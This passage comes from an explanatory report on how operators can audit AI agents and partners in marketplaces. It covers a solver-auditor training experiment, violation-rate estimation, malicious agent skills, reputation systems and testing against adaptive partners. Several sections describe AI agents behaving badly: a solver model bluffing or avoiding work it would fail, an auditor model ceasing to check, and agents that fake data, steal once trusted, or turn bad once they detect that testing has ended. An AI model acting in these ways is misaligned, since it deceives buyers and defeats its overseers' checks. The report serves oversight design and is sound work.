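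### A solver and an auditor in training

Agarwal and colleagues also studied the inspection game with two language models that learn from rewards. One, the solver, answers a question and is tempted to bluff, because ordinary training can reward answers that merely sound right. The other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. In their simplest version, the auditor earns r_catch for exposing a wrong answer, pays r_audit for every audit and loses r_fp for challenging a right one. The equilibrium share of wrong answers is then

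(r_audit + r_fp) / (r_catch + r_fp)

If there is no penalty for false alarms, the share of wrong answers is the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching a wrong answer, the counterpart of c / (d L). With a reward of 1 and an audit cost of 0.1, a tenth of the answers are wrong. Adding a false-alarm penalty of 1 raises the share to 55%, because the auditor now challenges only answers that are more likely wrong than right. The size of the solver's punishment affects how often the auditor checks but not the share of wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as Tsebelis's paradox.

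The training is meant to produce a solver that answers correctly and an auditor that rarely needs to step in. No fixed rewards make this an equilibrium as long as the solver can gain by bluffing, so the rewards keep changing during training.

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, as a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to make a faulty program fail, or wrote nothing. Training ran for 80 rounds on about 3,600 problems, and the solver was trained before the auditor in each round. In the adaptive run, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes for each round, favouring those that had recently given good results. It scored a correct program that the auditor left alone at 1, a caught bug at 0.5, a refusal to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed bug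 at −1.

The table shows how often the solver gave a wrong program on 200 problems outside the training set. The rate before training was 61.9%.

| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed rewards with penalties | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

With fixed rewards and penalties, the auditor stopped checking, and partway through training it was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common enough to leave it little incentive to look. That explanation fits the theory, but about 60% of the solver's programs on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The rewards may explain the silence better. The auditor lost nothing for staying silent about a bug, but it lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for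 an invalid test. For a small model that often writes bad tests, silence was probably the safest choice at almost any error rate. Under the 0-or-1 rewards, which had no penalties, the auditor kept checking, but the solver barely improved.

In the adaptive run, the solver improved mainly by declining problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer those, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. The auditor caught fewer bugs than under the 0-or-1 rewards. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained on 0-or-1 rewards. But it declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall, and under the researchers' scoring it did worse than the untrained model.

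Each method was trained only once, so some of the differences could be luck. The controller's choices also may not have mattered. It used each of the eight reward schemes between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final scores for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The third-highest score went to the scheme that, when used alone, made the auditor stop checking. The benefit may have come from switching schemes, regardless of which came next, and no other run switched at random to test this.

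## How can the violation rate be estimated if some violations are never seen?

The break-even rule and the ranking for a limited budget both need the violation rate, but an operator sees only the violations that its checks catch. If it checks a random share q of N jobs, it records on average

N p q d

violations. At a check rate of 10%, the marketplace records nine of its 100 bad jobs a day. If the record falls to four or five a day, cheating may have halved. But the operator may also have halved its checks, or workers may have learned to hide bad work so well that a check catches only 45% of it.

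Counting catches per check removes the second possibility. If the operator makes n random checks and catches V violations, its estimate of the violation rate is

p = V / (n d)

If checks catch 90% of violations (d = 0.9), nine catches in a day's 1,000 checks give an estimated violation rate of 1%. One day's estimate is rough, because chance alone can produce five catches or fourteen. After 30 days and about 270 catches, the estimate is probably within 12% of the true rate, provided that d is right.

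False alarms inflate the estimate. If a check also flags a share h of honest jobs, and F is the share of checked jobs that it flags, the corrected estimate is (F − h) / (d − h). At h = 1%, the 1,000 checks produce about 19 flags. An operator that treated them all as violations would estimate the rate at 2.1%.

The operator can decide whether to check without knowing p and d separately, because p d is the share of checks that find a violation. In the marketplace, checking pays if this share exceeds c / L, or one check in 200. But the operator needs d to estimate the loss from violations that checks miss. Suppose it checks every job and nine checks in 1,000 find a violation. The undetected loss is $2,000 a day if d is 90%, but $18,000 a day if d is 50%, in which case a better check is probably worth buying.

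### Measuring the catch probability

The operator can measure d, the check's detection rate, by seeding the work with jobs it knows are bad and counting how many the check catches. Errors planted to make sure an outside checker does its work can also be used for this. If the check catches 90 of 100 seeded jobs, d is probably between 83% and 94%.

Seeding measures d only for the kinds of violation that the operator plants. Suppose 1% of jobs are bad. Half of the bad jobs contain invented data, which the check catches 90% of the time, and half contain hidden backdoors, which it catches 10% of the time. The true d is 50%, so the check flags 0.5% of all jobs. An operator that seeds only invented data will measure d as 90% and estimate the violation rate as 0.5% / 0.9, or about 0.56%.

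Past catches are therefore a poor source of seeds. *MalSkillBench* (2026) is a test set for programs that scan agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent follows with its user's privileges. Of the 703 malicious skills the team gathered from public sources, 607 used the same trick of requiring fake software to be installed first. A scanner that recognised only this trick would catch 86% of them, so the team also generated examples of other attacks.

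Another way to measure d is to have people examine a sample that includes work the check has passed. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, did this for ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Two annotators read 180 skills without seeing the results from the registry's three scanners and decided which needed human review, a broader category than malicious. The scanners caught 61%, 25% and 22% of the skills that needed review. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% needed review.

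Xiong and Zhang note that these error rates apply only to the pool of 276 skills from which they drew their sample. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable skills in that pool. It flagged only about 8% of all skills in the registry, so its false-alarm rate there must be much lower. An operator should measure d on the same kind of work it checks every day.

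### What tax audits miss

Tax authorities have worked on this problem for decades. In the 1980s, the US Internal Revenue Service ran random audits to measure tax evasion, but its examiners missed some of it. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used a method called detection-controlled estimation to estimate how much they missed.

The method uses differences between examiners. If two examiners audit similar sets of returns and one finds twice as much evasion, the difference probably comes from the examiners. Feinstein fitted two equations together. One predicts how much a taxpayer underreports, given facts such as income and occupation, and the other predicts what fraction of that an examiner finds. A return with no finding may be honest, or the examiner may have missed the evasion, so the model adds the probabilities of these two cases.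 In the marketplace example, where p is the violation rate and d is the chance that a check detects a violation, the chance that a check finds nothing is (1 − p) + p (1 − d).

Examiners differed widely in how much evasion they detected, and the average one found about half of it. Feinstein concluded that total evasion was 1.94 times the detected amount in the 1982 data and 1.96 times in the 1985 data, with 90% margins of 0.42 and 0.49. These ratios put the income tax gap at $63.4 billion for 1982 and $83.7 billion for 1987, very close to the IRS's estimates.

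Differences between examiners are better evidence of relative skill than of absolute skill. Suppose two checkers in the marketplace each check 10,000 random jobs, and one finds 90 violations while the other finds 45. The first is twice as likely to catch a violation, but the results are equally consistent with a 1% violation rate and catch probabilities of 90% and 45%, or a 2% rate and catch probabilities of 45% and 22.5%. Feinstein's absolute figures depend partly on the statistical shape he assumed for evasion and detection, and he advised caution about them. He also assumed that examiners never reported evasion where there was none.

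Independent records can help establish the absolute violation rate. An earlier IRS study compared audit results with income documents filed by third parties. For every dollar of income on those documents that examiners had found without using the documents, they had missed another $2.28. A marketplace operator could make a similar comparison using complaints, by checking how many of the jobs that buyers later proved bad had passed a check. This would leave out violations that buyers never notice.

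Even random audits underestimate the violation rate if examiners can't recognise some kinds of evasion. Guyton, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues found that random audits miss most sophisticated evasion by rich taxpayers. After correcting for this, they estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the population to more than 20% in the top 1%, where undetected sophisticated evasion accounts for 6 percentage points. They attribute the use of sophisticated evasion partly to high audit rates at the top.

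More checking can therefore lower d. If the marketplace operator doubles its checks and catches per check fall by half, some workers may have stopped cheating, while others may have switched to violations that the check misses. Seeding the old kinds of violation would not distinguish between these two explanations.

Estimates also go out of date. The IRS (2023) based its projections for tax years 2020 and 2021 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers' habits may change slowly enough for audits that old to be useful, but many agents can switch to a new model in a day.

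### Checks aimed at suspicious cases

Operators usually check the jobs that look worst. This works well for preventing losses, but the violation rate among the checked jobs is a poor estimate of the rate among all jobs. In the earlier case, a cheap check sorts the 10,000 jobs into 2,000 with a violation rate of 4.6% and 8,000 with a rate of 0.1%. If the operator runs the $1 check only on the first group and applies the 4.6% rate to all jobs, it will expect 460 bad jobs a day instead of 100.

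If the operator assumed instead that the other 8,000 jobs had no violations, it would estimate a rate of 0.92%. That estimate is nearly right until workers learn what a harmless job looks like. If the violation rate in the unchecked group then rose to 2%, the operator would lose another $30,400 a day with no change in its record.

Checking a random 400 of those 8,000 jobs costs $400 a day and prevents this. Each catch in the sample represents 20 bad jobs. The sample produces about one catch every three days at a violation rate of 0.1%, and seven a day at 2%.

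*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of malicious skills to confirm its findings by running them. The team collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026, searched them for suspicious patterns, and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers for up to 60 seconds each. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. That rate omits any malicious skills that matched no pattern or did nothing suspicious while running.

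Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound. When they re-read a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which implies about 80 among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the test run had not set off. If all such candidates were malicious, the rate would be about 4%. The re-reading gives no information about the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

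In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026, without filtering them by suspicion. They flagged 338 (5.4%), rating 206 malicious and 132 suspicious. Both teams covered the skillsmp marketplace. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.19% of its skills as malicious, while Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in 6.6%, about 35 times that share.

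The filter explains only part of this gap. Pandey and colleagues' verdicts are scores from an AI model, not confirmed attacks, and about a third of the skills with threat signs were hacking tools that their developers had published openly. The study also left out the most and least popular skills.

### What a clean record proves

If the violation rate is p, the chance that n random checks all find nothing is (1 − p d)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about

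3 / (n d)

so after n clean checks, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below this figure. In the marketplace, 600 clean checks put the rate below 0.56%, the break-even rate.

The operator needs 3L / c clean checks to get below the break-even rate. This number doesn't depend on d, because a weaker check loosens the bound and raises the break-even rate by the same factor. The checks cost 3L in total, or $600 in the marketplace. For jobs with $5,000 at stake, the operator needs 15,000 clean checks, which cost $15,000.

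If one check catches a violation, the 3 rises to about 4.7 and the operator needs about 950 checks. Many populations that are safe to leave unchecked will fail the test. For example, if the true violation rate is 0.3%, the chance of 600 clean checks in a row is only 20%.

Pandey and colleagues used this bound on their own scanner. They drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 it had passed, read every file, and found no threats. This puts the share of threats among the passed skills below about 2.1%, which still allows for about 125 missed threats. Together with the 338 skills the scanner flagged, those would make up 7.3% of all the skills scanned. The bound assumes that the readers would have recognised any threat. If they would have missed one in ten, the bound rises to 2.4%.

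The bound requires random checks and a violation rate that stays the same while they run. It is also loose for a worker with a short history, since 50 clean checks only give an upper bound of 6.7% on the violation rate.

### How common are malicious skills?

Koi, a company that sells security scanning, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, and judged 341 of them (11.9%) malicious, but gave no estimate of how many it had missed (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). Underhill (2026) reported the audit on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. In August 2026, Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) repeated the widely quoted figure that an audit had found 12% of the marketplace's skills to be malicious. The post named no source, but the figure matches Koi's.

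Of those 341 skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign that used nearly identical tactics. The other six make up 0.2% of the registry. The 12% therefore mostly reflects one group's malware uploads in the weeks before the audit. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or under 8%. By June, the registry had grown to about 65,000 skills, so the 12% was badly out of date when Red Hat repeated it.

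The registry's own count is far lower. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the registry's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The registry rated 0.3% malicious and 37.8% suspicious, a label that means only that someone should review the skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, decline to treat these figures as a measure of how common malicious skills are. The snapshot also leaves out skills the registry had already removed, which may include some of those Koi found, since Koi had sent the registry its full list.

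Other counts depend heavily on the definition:

- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, which found 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a legitimate one.
- *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 malicious skills on ClawHub that its team confirmed by hand. The team did not have time to review everything its detectors had flagged, and it counted copies of the same skill separately.
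- *Context Matters* (2026) reports that at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills on a marketplace called Skills.sh. Of the 27,111 skills there that five scanners all examined, the five agreed on only 33, or 0.12%.

| Count | Skills examined | Share | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 | 11.9% malicious | how many it missed |
| Pandey and colleagues, July–August 2026 | 6,309 | 5.4% flagged | how many flags were right |
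| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 | 0.3% malicious | skills already removed, errors in the automated verdicts |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | 0.16% confirmed | dormant attacks, skills that matched no pattern |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 0.06% hidden malicious | anything its detector did not flag |

The highest share is about 200 times the lowest. For a buyer who would lose $200 to a bad skill, the marketplace's break-even rate of 0.56% lies between them, so we can't tell from these counts whether a $1 check is worthwhile. But a malicious skill can steal passwords and empty a cryptocurrency wallet. If the loss is $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.02%, and the check is worthwhile even at the lowest share, provided that it rarely rejects honest skills.

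These figures are all shares of listings, whereas p is a share of interactions. The two can differ a lot, because the top tenth of ClawHub's skills receive 47% of the downloads. In Pandey and colleagues' sample from ClawHub, 4.6% of the least downloaded skills showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% of the most downloaded. On skillsmp, which shows stars instead of downloads, the share did not clearly vary with popularity.

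### Fraud in payments that agents start

Figures on payment fraud are weaker still, because they usually omit the total number of transactions. Vorniceanu (2026) reports that a Visa risk unit saw a 25% rise in malicious transactions started by bots. If the total number of bot transactions stayed the same, the violation rate could have risen from 0.01% to 0.0125%, or from 4% to 5%. If the total grew by more than 25%, the rate fell. These bots may include simple scripts as well as AI agents.

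RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* cites a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports to the UK's national fraud service that named AI as an enabler. Because the figure counts reports, it misses victims who never noticed the fraud or didn't know that AI played a part, and it would rise if people simply became more alert to AI. It also covers any AI-assisted fraud, such as a convincing fake email to a person, not only payments by agents. Under UK rules, it is unclear whether a payment made by a tricked agent counts as authorised, so such cases will be hard to classify.

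Even a rate based on a proper total could understate the risk to a buyer dealing with strangers. Ling and colleagues classed 85% of the x402 payments they examined as either fictitious or internal to one group of wallets. If 1% of all recorded payments were fraudulent and all the fraud fell on the remaining 15%, that buyer would face a rate of 6.7%.

### The rate a particular operator faces

An operator's violation rate may be very different from the average, because bad actors choose their targets. Of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own. Someone looking for a wallet tracker faced a much higher rate of malicious skills than someone looking for a recipe helper.

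Fraudsters also go where checks are weakest. Vorniceanu describes how ChatGPT recommended fake shops that impersonated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer whose website had closed. Marketplaces such as Amazon spend heavily on verifying sellers, but these shops only had to appear in the pages the model searched.

Suppose two marketplaces each handle 10,000 jobs a day, and 200 of the 20,000 jobs are bad. The first checks every job but misses 10% of the bad ones. The second checks none, so every bad job gets through. If bad workers divide their jobs in proportion to the chance of getting one through, they send about 18 to the first marketplace and 182 to the second. The average violation rate is 1%, but the rate is 0.18% at the first marketplace and 1.8% at the second.

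The first operator will correctly estimate from its own checks that its violation rate is 0.18%, well below break-even. If it therefore stops checking, the bad jobs will split evenly between the two marketplaces, raising its violation rate to 1% and its total daily cost from about $10,400 to $20,000.

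## When does a good record justify fewer checks?

An operator that knows only the marketplace's overall violation rate checks every partner equally. With a record for each partner, it can check the reliable ones less. How much less it can safely check depends on why a partner has behaved well. A competent partner will probably keep doing good work, but one that is honest because honesty is profitable may start cheating once cheating becomes more profitable.

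### A partner that does not change

Suppose each worker has a fixed violation rate that the operator does not know. Before a newcomer's first job, the best guess is the ambient rate of 1%. Bayesian updating combines that guess with what the checks find. The usual tool is the beta distribution, which expresses a belief about an unknown share as if it came from earlier observations. Let the ambient rate count as 100 imaginary checks that caught 0.9 violations. After n real checks that caught V violations, the estimated violation rate is

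(0.9 + V) / (0.9 × (100 + n))

where the 0.9 in the denominator is the catch probability. For a clean record this is simply 1 / (100 + n).

| Clean checks | Estimated violation rate | Average saving from checking a $200 job | Loss per job below which a $1 check doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $1.80 | $111 |
| 10 | 0.91% | $1.64 | $122 |
| 100 | 0.50% | $0.90 | $222 |
| 600 | 0.14% | $0.26 | $778 |

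On $200 jobs, the estimated violation rate falls to the break-even rate of 0.56% after 80 clean checks, and the operator can then check only a small random sample. Reaching break-even takes 280 checks if one of them has caught a violation, and $5,000 jobs require 4,400 clean checks. These figures use the average estimate, but the 95% upper bound takes 600 clean checks to fall to 0.56%. For an agent with many jobs ahead, it makes sense to continue a little past 80 checks, because catching a violation would change how the operator treats all of those jobs.

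The 100 imaginary checks are an assumption about how much workers differ. If most workers are nearly perfect and a few are terrible, the ambient rate should count for less, perhaps 10 checks, and eight clean checks are enough. If all the workers run the same model and fail at about the same rate, the ambient rate might count for 1,000 checks, and the operator needs 800 clean ones. The operator can estimate how many checks the ambient rate should count for from how widely catch rates have varied between workers.

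*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar count for agents that report one another's violations. A new agent starts as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 2/3. One false report lowers this to 1/2, and a report from an agent below 2/3 no longer triggers a check by itself. Reputations move quickly at first because the starting record is equivalent to only three reports. But under a plain count, an agent could file one false report in every four and still keep its reputation above 2/3 in the long run. The paper also studies rules that penalize false reports more heavily.

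### What a record is worth to its owner

Now take a worker that weighs its options. It charges $22 for a job that costs it $20 to do, so it earns $2 a job. Its discount factor is 0.99 per job, meaning that a dollar earned one job later is worth 99 cents to it now. Part of that discount is impatience, and part is the chance that the business will end. Counting the job in hand, honest work is worth

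$2 / (1 − 0.99) = $200

If a buyer leaves more than $200 within the worker's reach, for instance by paying in advance, the worker gains more by taking the money and disappearing than by staying honest. The record therefore protects the buyer only up to that amount, and a longer clean history does not raise the limit. After 600 clean checks, the table above would allow unchecked jobs with up to $778 at stake. That is reasonable if the risk is a mistake, but too much if the worker can take the money.

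The limit depends heavily on the discount factor. The record is worth $2,000 at a discount factor of 0.999 and $20 at 0.9. A worker whose owner plans to shut it down next week has almost nothing to lose by cheating. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls this a sudden exit, in which a seller that no longer needs its good reputation uses it up by cheating and then leaves.

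A worker's record, like a single deposit, has to cover everything the worker holds at one time. If 20 buyers each pay $30 in advance because of the same public score, the worker can take $600, though each buyer sees only $30 at risk. *AgentValve* (2026) raises this objection to basing payments on a global score, because the score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. In its scheme, agents extend limited capacity to one another. A cheat can form a group with fake identities, but they cannot increase the capacity that honest agents have extended to the group.

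### Starting again under a new name

The $200 figure assumes that a thief can't return under a new identity. If a new identity costs $30 and newcomers get the same jobs on the same terms, the thief loses only that $30 and the $2 it would have earned on the job.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for the early internet. They showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment from established players. They also proved that no arrangement does much better in a large population where players meet at random, eventually leave, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. The social cost in the title is that honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Alternatives include charging for each name or committing people to a single identifier.

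In the marketplace, the operator could collect dues by making newcomers pay for their own $1 checks on their first 80 jobs. At a discount factor of 0.99, this costs a newcomer about $55. A thief would lose $87 in total (the $30, the $55 and the $2 margin), so buyers can safely leave about that much unguarded. To raise the limit to $150, the operator would have to make newcomers work without profit for about 90 jobs.

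Most cheating is less visible than running off with the money. A worker that invents data and saves the $20 of computing loses its record only if a check catches the fabrication. The value of the record is then the penalty S in the deterrence condition, q d ≥ G / (G + S).

| What happens to a worker that is caught | What it loses | Check rate that deters a $20 gain |
|---|---|---|
| It returns under a free new name | $2 | even 100% is too low |
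| It pays $30 for a new name | $32 | 43% |
| It pays $30 and then the dues | $87 | 21% |
| It can't return | $200 | 10% |

A good record can therefore justify fewer checks, but not as few as the estimated violation rate alone suggests. Based on that estimate, a 5% sample is plenty for a worker with 600 clean checks. But if that worker can buy a new name and pay the dues again, faking every job is profitable at that sampling rate.

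### When a better record raises the temptation

Buyers usually entrust more to partners with better records, so an agent with a better record has more within its reach. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models such an agent, describing its record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level F is how good its ratings are, and the maturity M is how much evidence supports them, with recent activity counting most. The volume of business that buyers entrust to the agent rises with both, and in the paper's baseline it equals the square root of F × M.

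In each period, the agent either acts honestly or steals once. An honest agent earns a fee, set at 6% of the volume in the baseline, and decides how much effort to put into quality, which improves its later ratings. A thief takes 70% of the volume at once, pays a re-entry cost equal to 5% of the largest possible volume, and starts again with almost no record.

Both staying honest and stealing become more valuable as volume grows, so the outcome depends on which value grows faster. When each period changes the record only slightly, a dollar of volume is worth f / (1 − β) to an honest agent, where f is the fee and β the discount factor. At β = 0.95 this is $1.20, more than the 70 cents a thief would get, so a better record makes the agent more honest. At β = 0.9 it is only 60 cents, so a better record makes theft more tempting. The re-entry cost still deters agents with little business, but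 by the paper's formula, theft pays once volume exceeds about 45% of its maximum. An agent with perfect ratings reaches that volume at a maturity of 0.2, so established agents steal while newcomers stay honest.

A stake tied to volume can remove the agent's incentive to steal. The agent deposits a share of the volume entrusted to it and forfeits the deposit if it steals. Suppose locking up the money costs the agent 3% per period. At β = 0.9, a 5% stake means theft pays only above 69% of the maximum volume, and an 8% stake means it never pays. If the agent cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61%. A patient agent needs a much smaller stake because it also values keeping its good record. At β = 0.8, the necessary stake rises to about 41%.

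Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and may reduce it, because the locked money makes future business less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, since demanding too much could reduce fraud but increase bad work. Effort also tends to rise with maturity and to fall as ratings improve, because a nearly perfect score leaves little to gain.

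They also found that forcing an agent that steals to start again with a new identity generally left fewer situations in which theft was profitable than letting it continue under the old one with a lower score. Expelling the agent is therefore better than lowering its score, provided that the new identity starts near zero.

The 70% and 6% are illustrative values, not measurements from a market. The model also assumes that an agent loses its record whenever it steals. It includes no undetected cheating, so it cannot show how much checking an operator could drop.

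### What the scores on ERC-8004 contain

A record gives an agent a reason to behave well only if it reflects what the agent did. Xiong and colleagues tested this for ERC-8004, using 173,473 registered identities and 155,300 feedback records on three blockchains. Besides the fake reviewers and the low price of a review, they found that almost none of the feedback included evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

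Reviewers might have paid without saying so. On Base, where this could be checked, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of transfer that an x402 payment in digital dollars requires. A buyer there that counted only reviews with proof of payment would have about 740 records for 28,592 rated agents.

The scores also mix units. Some reviewers use a scale from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and 732 records on Base contain revenue figures averaging about 1,640. The standard's summary function takes a plain average, so a single extremely negative review could bring an agent's score to zero, even for the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. Capping scores at 100 would prevent this, but between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, could still reach an average of 90 with five or fewer perfect reviews.

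Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry, as deployed, cannot serve as a signal of trust. They could not test directly whether highly rated agents do better work, because the work happens off the blockchain. Their test for fake reviewers looks for wallets first funded from the same source, and it may catch some innocent reviewers because strangers can share a source. But the missing evidence of payment does not depend on that test, and it is reason enough for a buyer to ignore these scores when setting a check rate.

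Agents also have little incentive to protect a good record. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments over roughly three months. An agent that earns so little loses almost nothing by abandoning its name, however good its reviews are.

### Records built on easy jobs

Even honest feedback can mislead if the jobs behind it were small. A seller can behave well in many cheap transactions and then cheat in an expensive one, which researchers who study electronic markets call the value-imbalance problem. If the marketplace's record counts every clean check equally, a worker could do 600 five-cent jobs honestly, earn $30, and qualify for unchecked jobs with up to $778 at stake.

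One answer is to limit transaction size. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) compares earlier designs and credits the Trunits model with solving the problem this way. The operator could also keep a separate record for each size of job, so that a worker's 600 small jobs count for little when it first asks for a large one. This requires more checks, because each record starts from the ambient rate.

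The same problem arises when an operator counts an agent's good record in one skill partly towards another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies a score that averages the evidence from both skills, giving the borrowed evidence a lower weight. If an agent has no jobs in the new skill, the average contains only borrowed evidence, so the weight cancels out and the agent's score in the new skill equals its score in the old one. In the experiment, one fabricated success at note-taking misled the choice of agent for phone tasks as badly as 24 did, so limiting the number of easy successes that count doesn't help.

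The score fails because it has no starting estimate to outweigh the borrowed evidence. If borrowed evidence has a weight of 5%, 24 successes in another skill count as 1.2 clean checks. Added to the 100 imaginary checks from earlier, they lower the estimated violation rate from 1% to 0.99%.

### Testing a partner that can turn bad

Suppose a buyer wants to test a partner thoroughly and then trust it with one large job. If the partner can deteriorate or cheat after seeing the test results, even an enormous number of clean tests may not be enough. Lyu and Xu (2026) prove this in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* for a player who practises a strategy against an opponent that learns, then decides whether to use it in the next game. In the buyer's case, the opponent is the partner and a win is a good job. The buyer wants to certify the partner only if the chance that its next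 job is good is above some standard.

Lyu and Xu study rules that decide when to stop testing a partner purely from its results. They require that the rule certify a substandard partner with a probability of at most ε, say 5%, whatever the partner does. They prove that such a rule also certifies a consistently good partner at most 5% of the time, which makes it useless. The partner sees the same results as the buyer, so it knows when testing will stop and can turn bad at that moment. Until then, its results look exactly like those of a partner that stays good. Randomizing the final decision doesn't help, because it lowers both partners' chances of being certified equally.

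The buyer has to keep the stopping time secret so that the partner has to guess when to turn bad. The chance of certifying the partner at any given moment must be at most 5%, because the partner might have picked that moment to turn bad. To certify a good partner 95% of the time, the buyer therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping moments.

This makes testing expensive. If r is the required share of good jobs and m is how far the partner exceeds it, the number of tests is of the order of

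r (1 − r) / (ε m²)

For a partner that can't change, the 1/ε in the formula would be log(1/ε). Cutting the tolerated error ε from 5% to 0.5% would then take about 1.8 times as many tests, but it takes ten times as many against an adaptive partner. The partner must also keep its lead over the standard through all of those tests. If the standard is 90%, the partner delivers good work 91% of the time and ε is 5%, the proofs show that at least 1,125 tests are necessary in the worst case and that 640,000 are enough. Because these bounds are so far apart, the formula is a better guide to how the number of tests grows than to the number itself.

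Their method, SPAR, draws a secret random threshold before testing. It adds to a running total whenever the evidence in the partner's favour reaches a new high, and certifies the partner when the total passes the threshold. In one set of 20,000 simulated runs, in which the better of two strategies weakened as it won more games, SPAR chose correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a standard likelihood-ratio test that used the same early screening.

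Testing can also reduce the quality it measures. Lyu and Xu replayed recorded matches of rock-paper-scissors between 21 people and a program that learns its opponent's habits, to find a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. Their procedure succeeded in 8.8% of replays when 80 more rounds were available but in only 1.6% when 200 were available, because the first screening then took 32 rounds instead of two and gave the program more time to learn.

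The theory assumes that a strategy that has fallen below the standard does not recover while the player keeps using it. A worker that cheats occasionally and then returns to good work would violate that assumption. The worker must also not learn that testing has ended, so a public "verified" badge would undo the protection. The certificate covers only the next job, so for a steady stream of jobs, random checks at a rate that deters cheating are simpler than repeated certification.

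### After a model update

A worker's violation rate can also change unintentionally when its owner replaces the underlying model, even though its name and record stay the same. The operator can allow for this by giving the old evidence less weight. Suppose a worker has 600 clean checks and the operator counts them as 60 after an update. The estimated violation rate then rises from 0.14% to 0.63%, and the worker has to pass 20 more checks before the operator goes back to sampling its $200 jobs. To decide how much weight to keep, the operator can look at how well workers' catch rates before past updates predicted their catch rates afterwards.

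Owners do not always announce updates, so the operator can let all evidence fade, as Gatta and colleagues do with maturity. If every check loses 1% of its weight with each later check, a clean record of any length counts for at most 100 checks. The estimated violation rate then never falls below 0.5%, and the operator keeps checking every job with more than $222 at stake.

A change of owner is harder to handle. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, and an owner can replace the file describing the agent at any time. A transfer clears the agent's payout address, but the reviews stay attached to the token. Xiong and colleagues traced one account that passed 6,909 of its 6,975 identities on to other addresses. The account seems to have been a platform handing out new identities, but a dealer in good records could transfer them the same way. If a record is worth $200 to an honest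 owner and a thief could use it to steal $500, both gain from a sale at a price in between. To prevent such sales, an operator has to treat a worker with a new owner as a newcomer.

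## When should a whole system move to stricter or looser checking?

Some changes affect the whole marketplace at once, such as most workers moving to a new version of the same model or a gang of fake sellers arriving. Records of individual partners reflect such changes slowly, so the operator also needs system-wide rules that specify what to measure, which results trigger stricter or looser checking, how fast the new level takes effect, and who decides.

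### An alarm built from 60 checks

Suppose the violation rate is usually 0.3%, so the operator checks only 60 random jobs a day. If those checks find two or more violations, it starts checking every job. When each check finds a violation with probability x, the chance of an alarm is

1 − (1 − x)^60 − 60 x (1 − x)^59

The two subtracted terms are the chances of finding no violations and exactly one.

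| Violation rate | Checks that find a violation | Chance of an alarm each day | Average days to an alarm | Daily saving from checking every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.27% | 1.2% | 86 | −$4,600 |
| 0.56% (break-even) | 0.5% | 4% | 27 | $0 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 10% | 10 | $8,000 |
| 5.6% | 5% | 81% | 1.2 | $89,500 |

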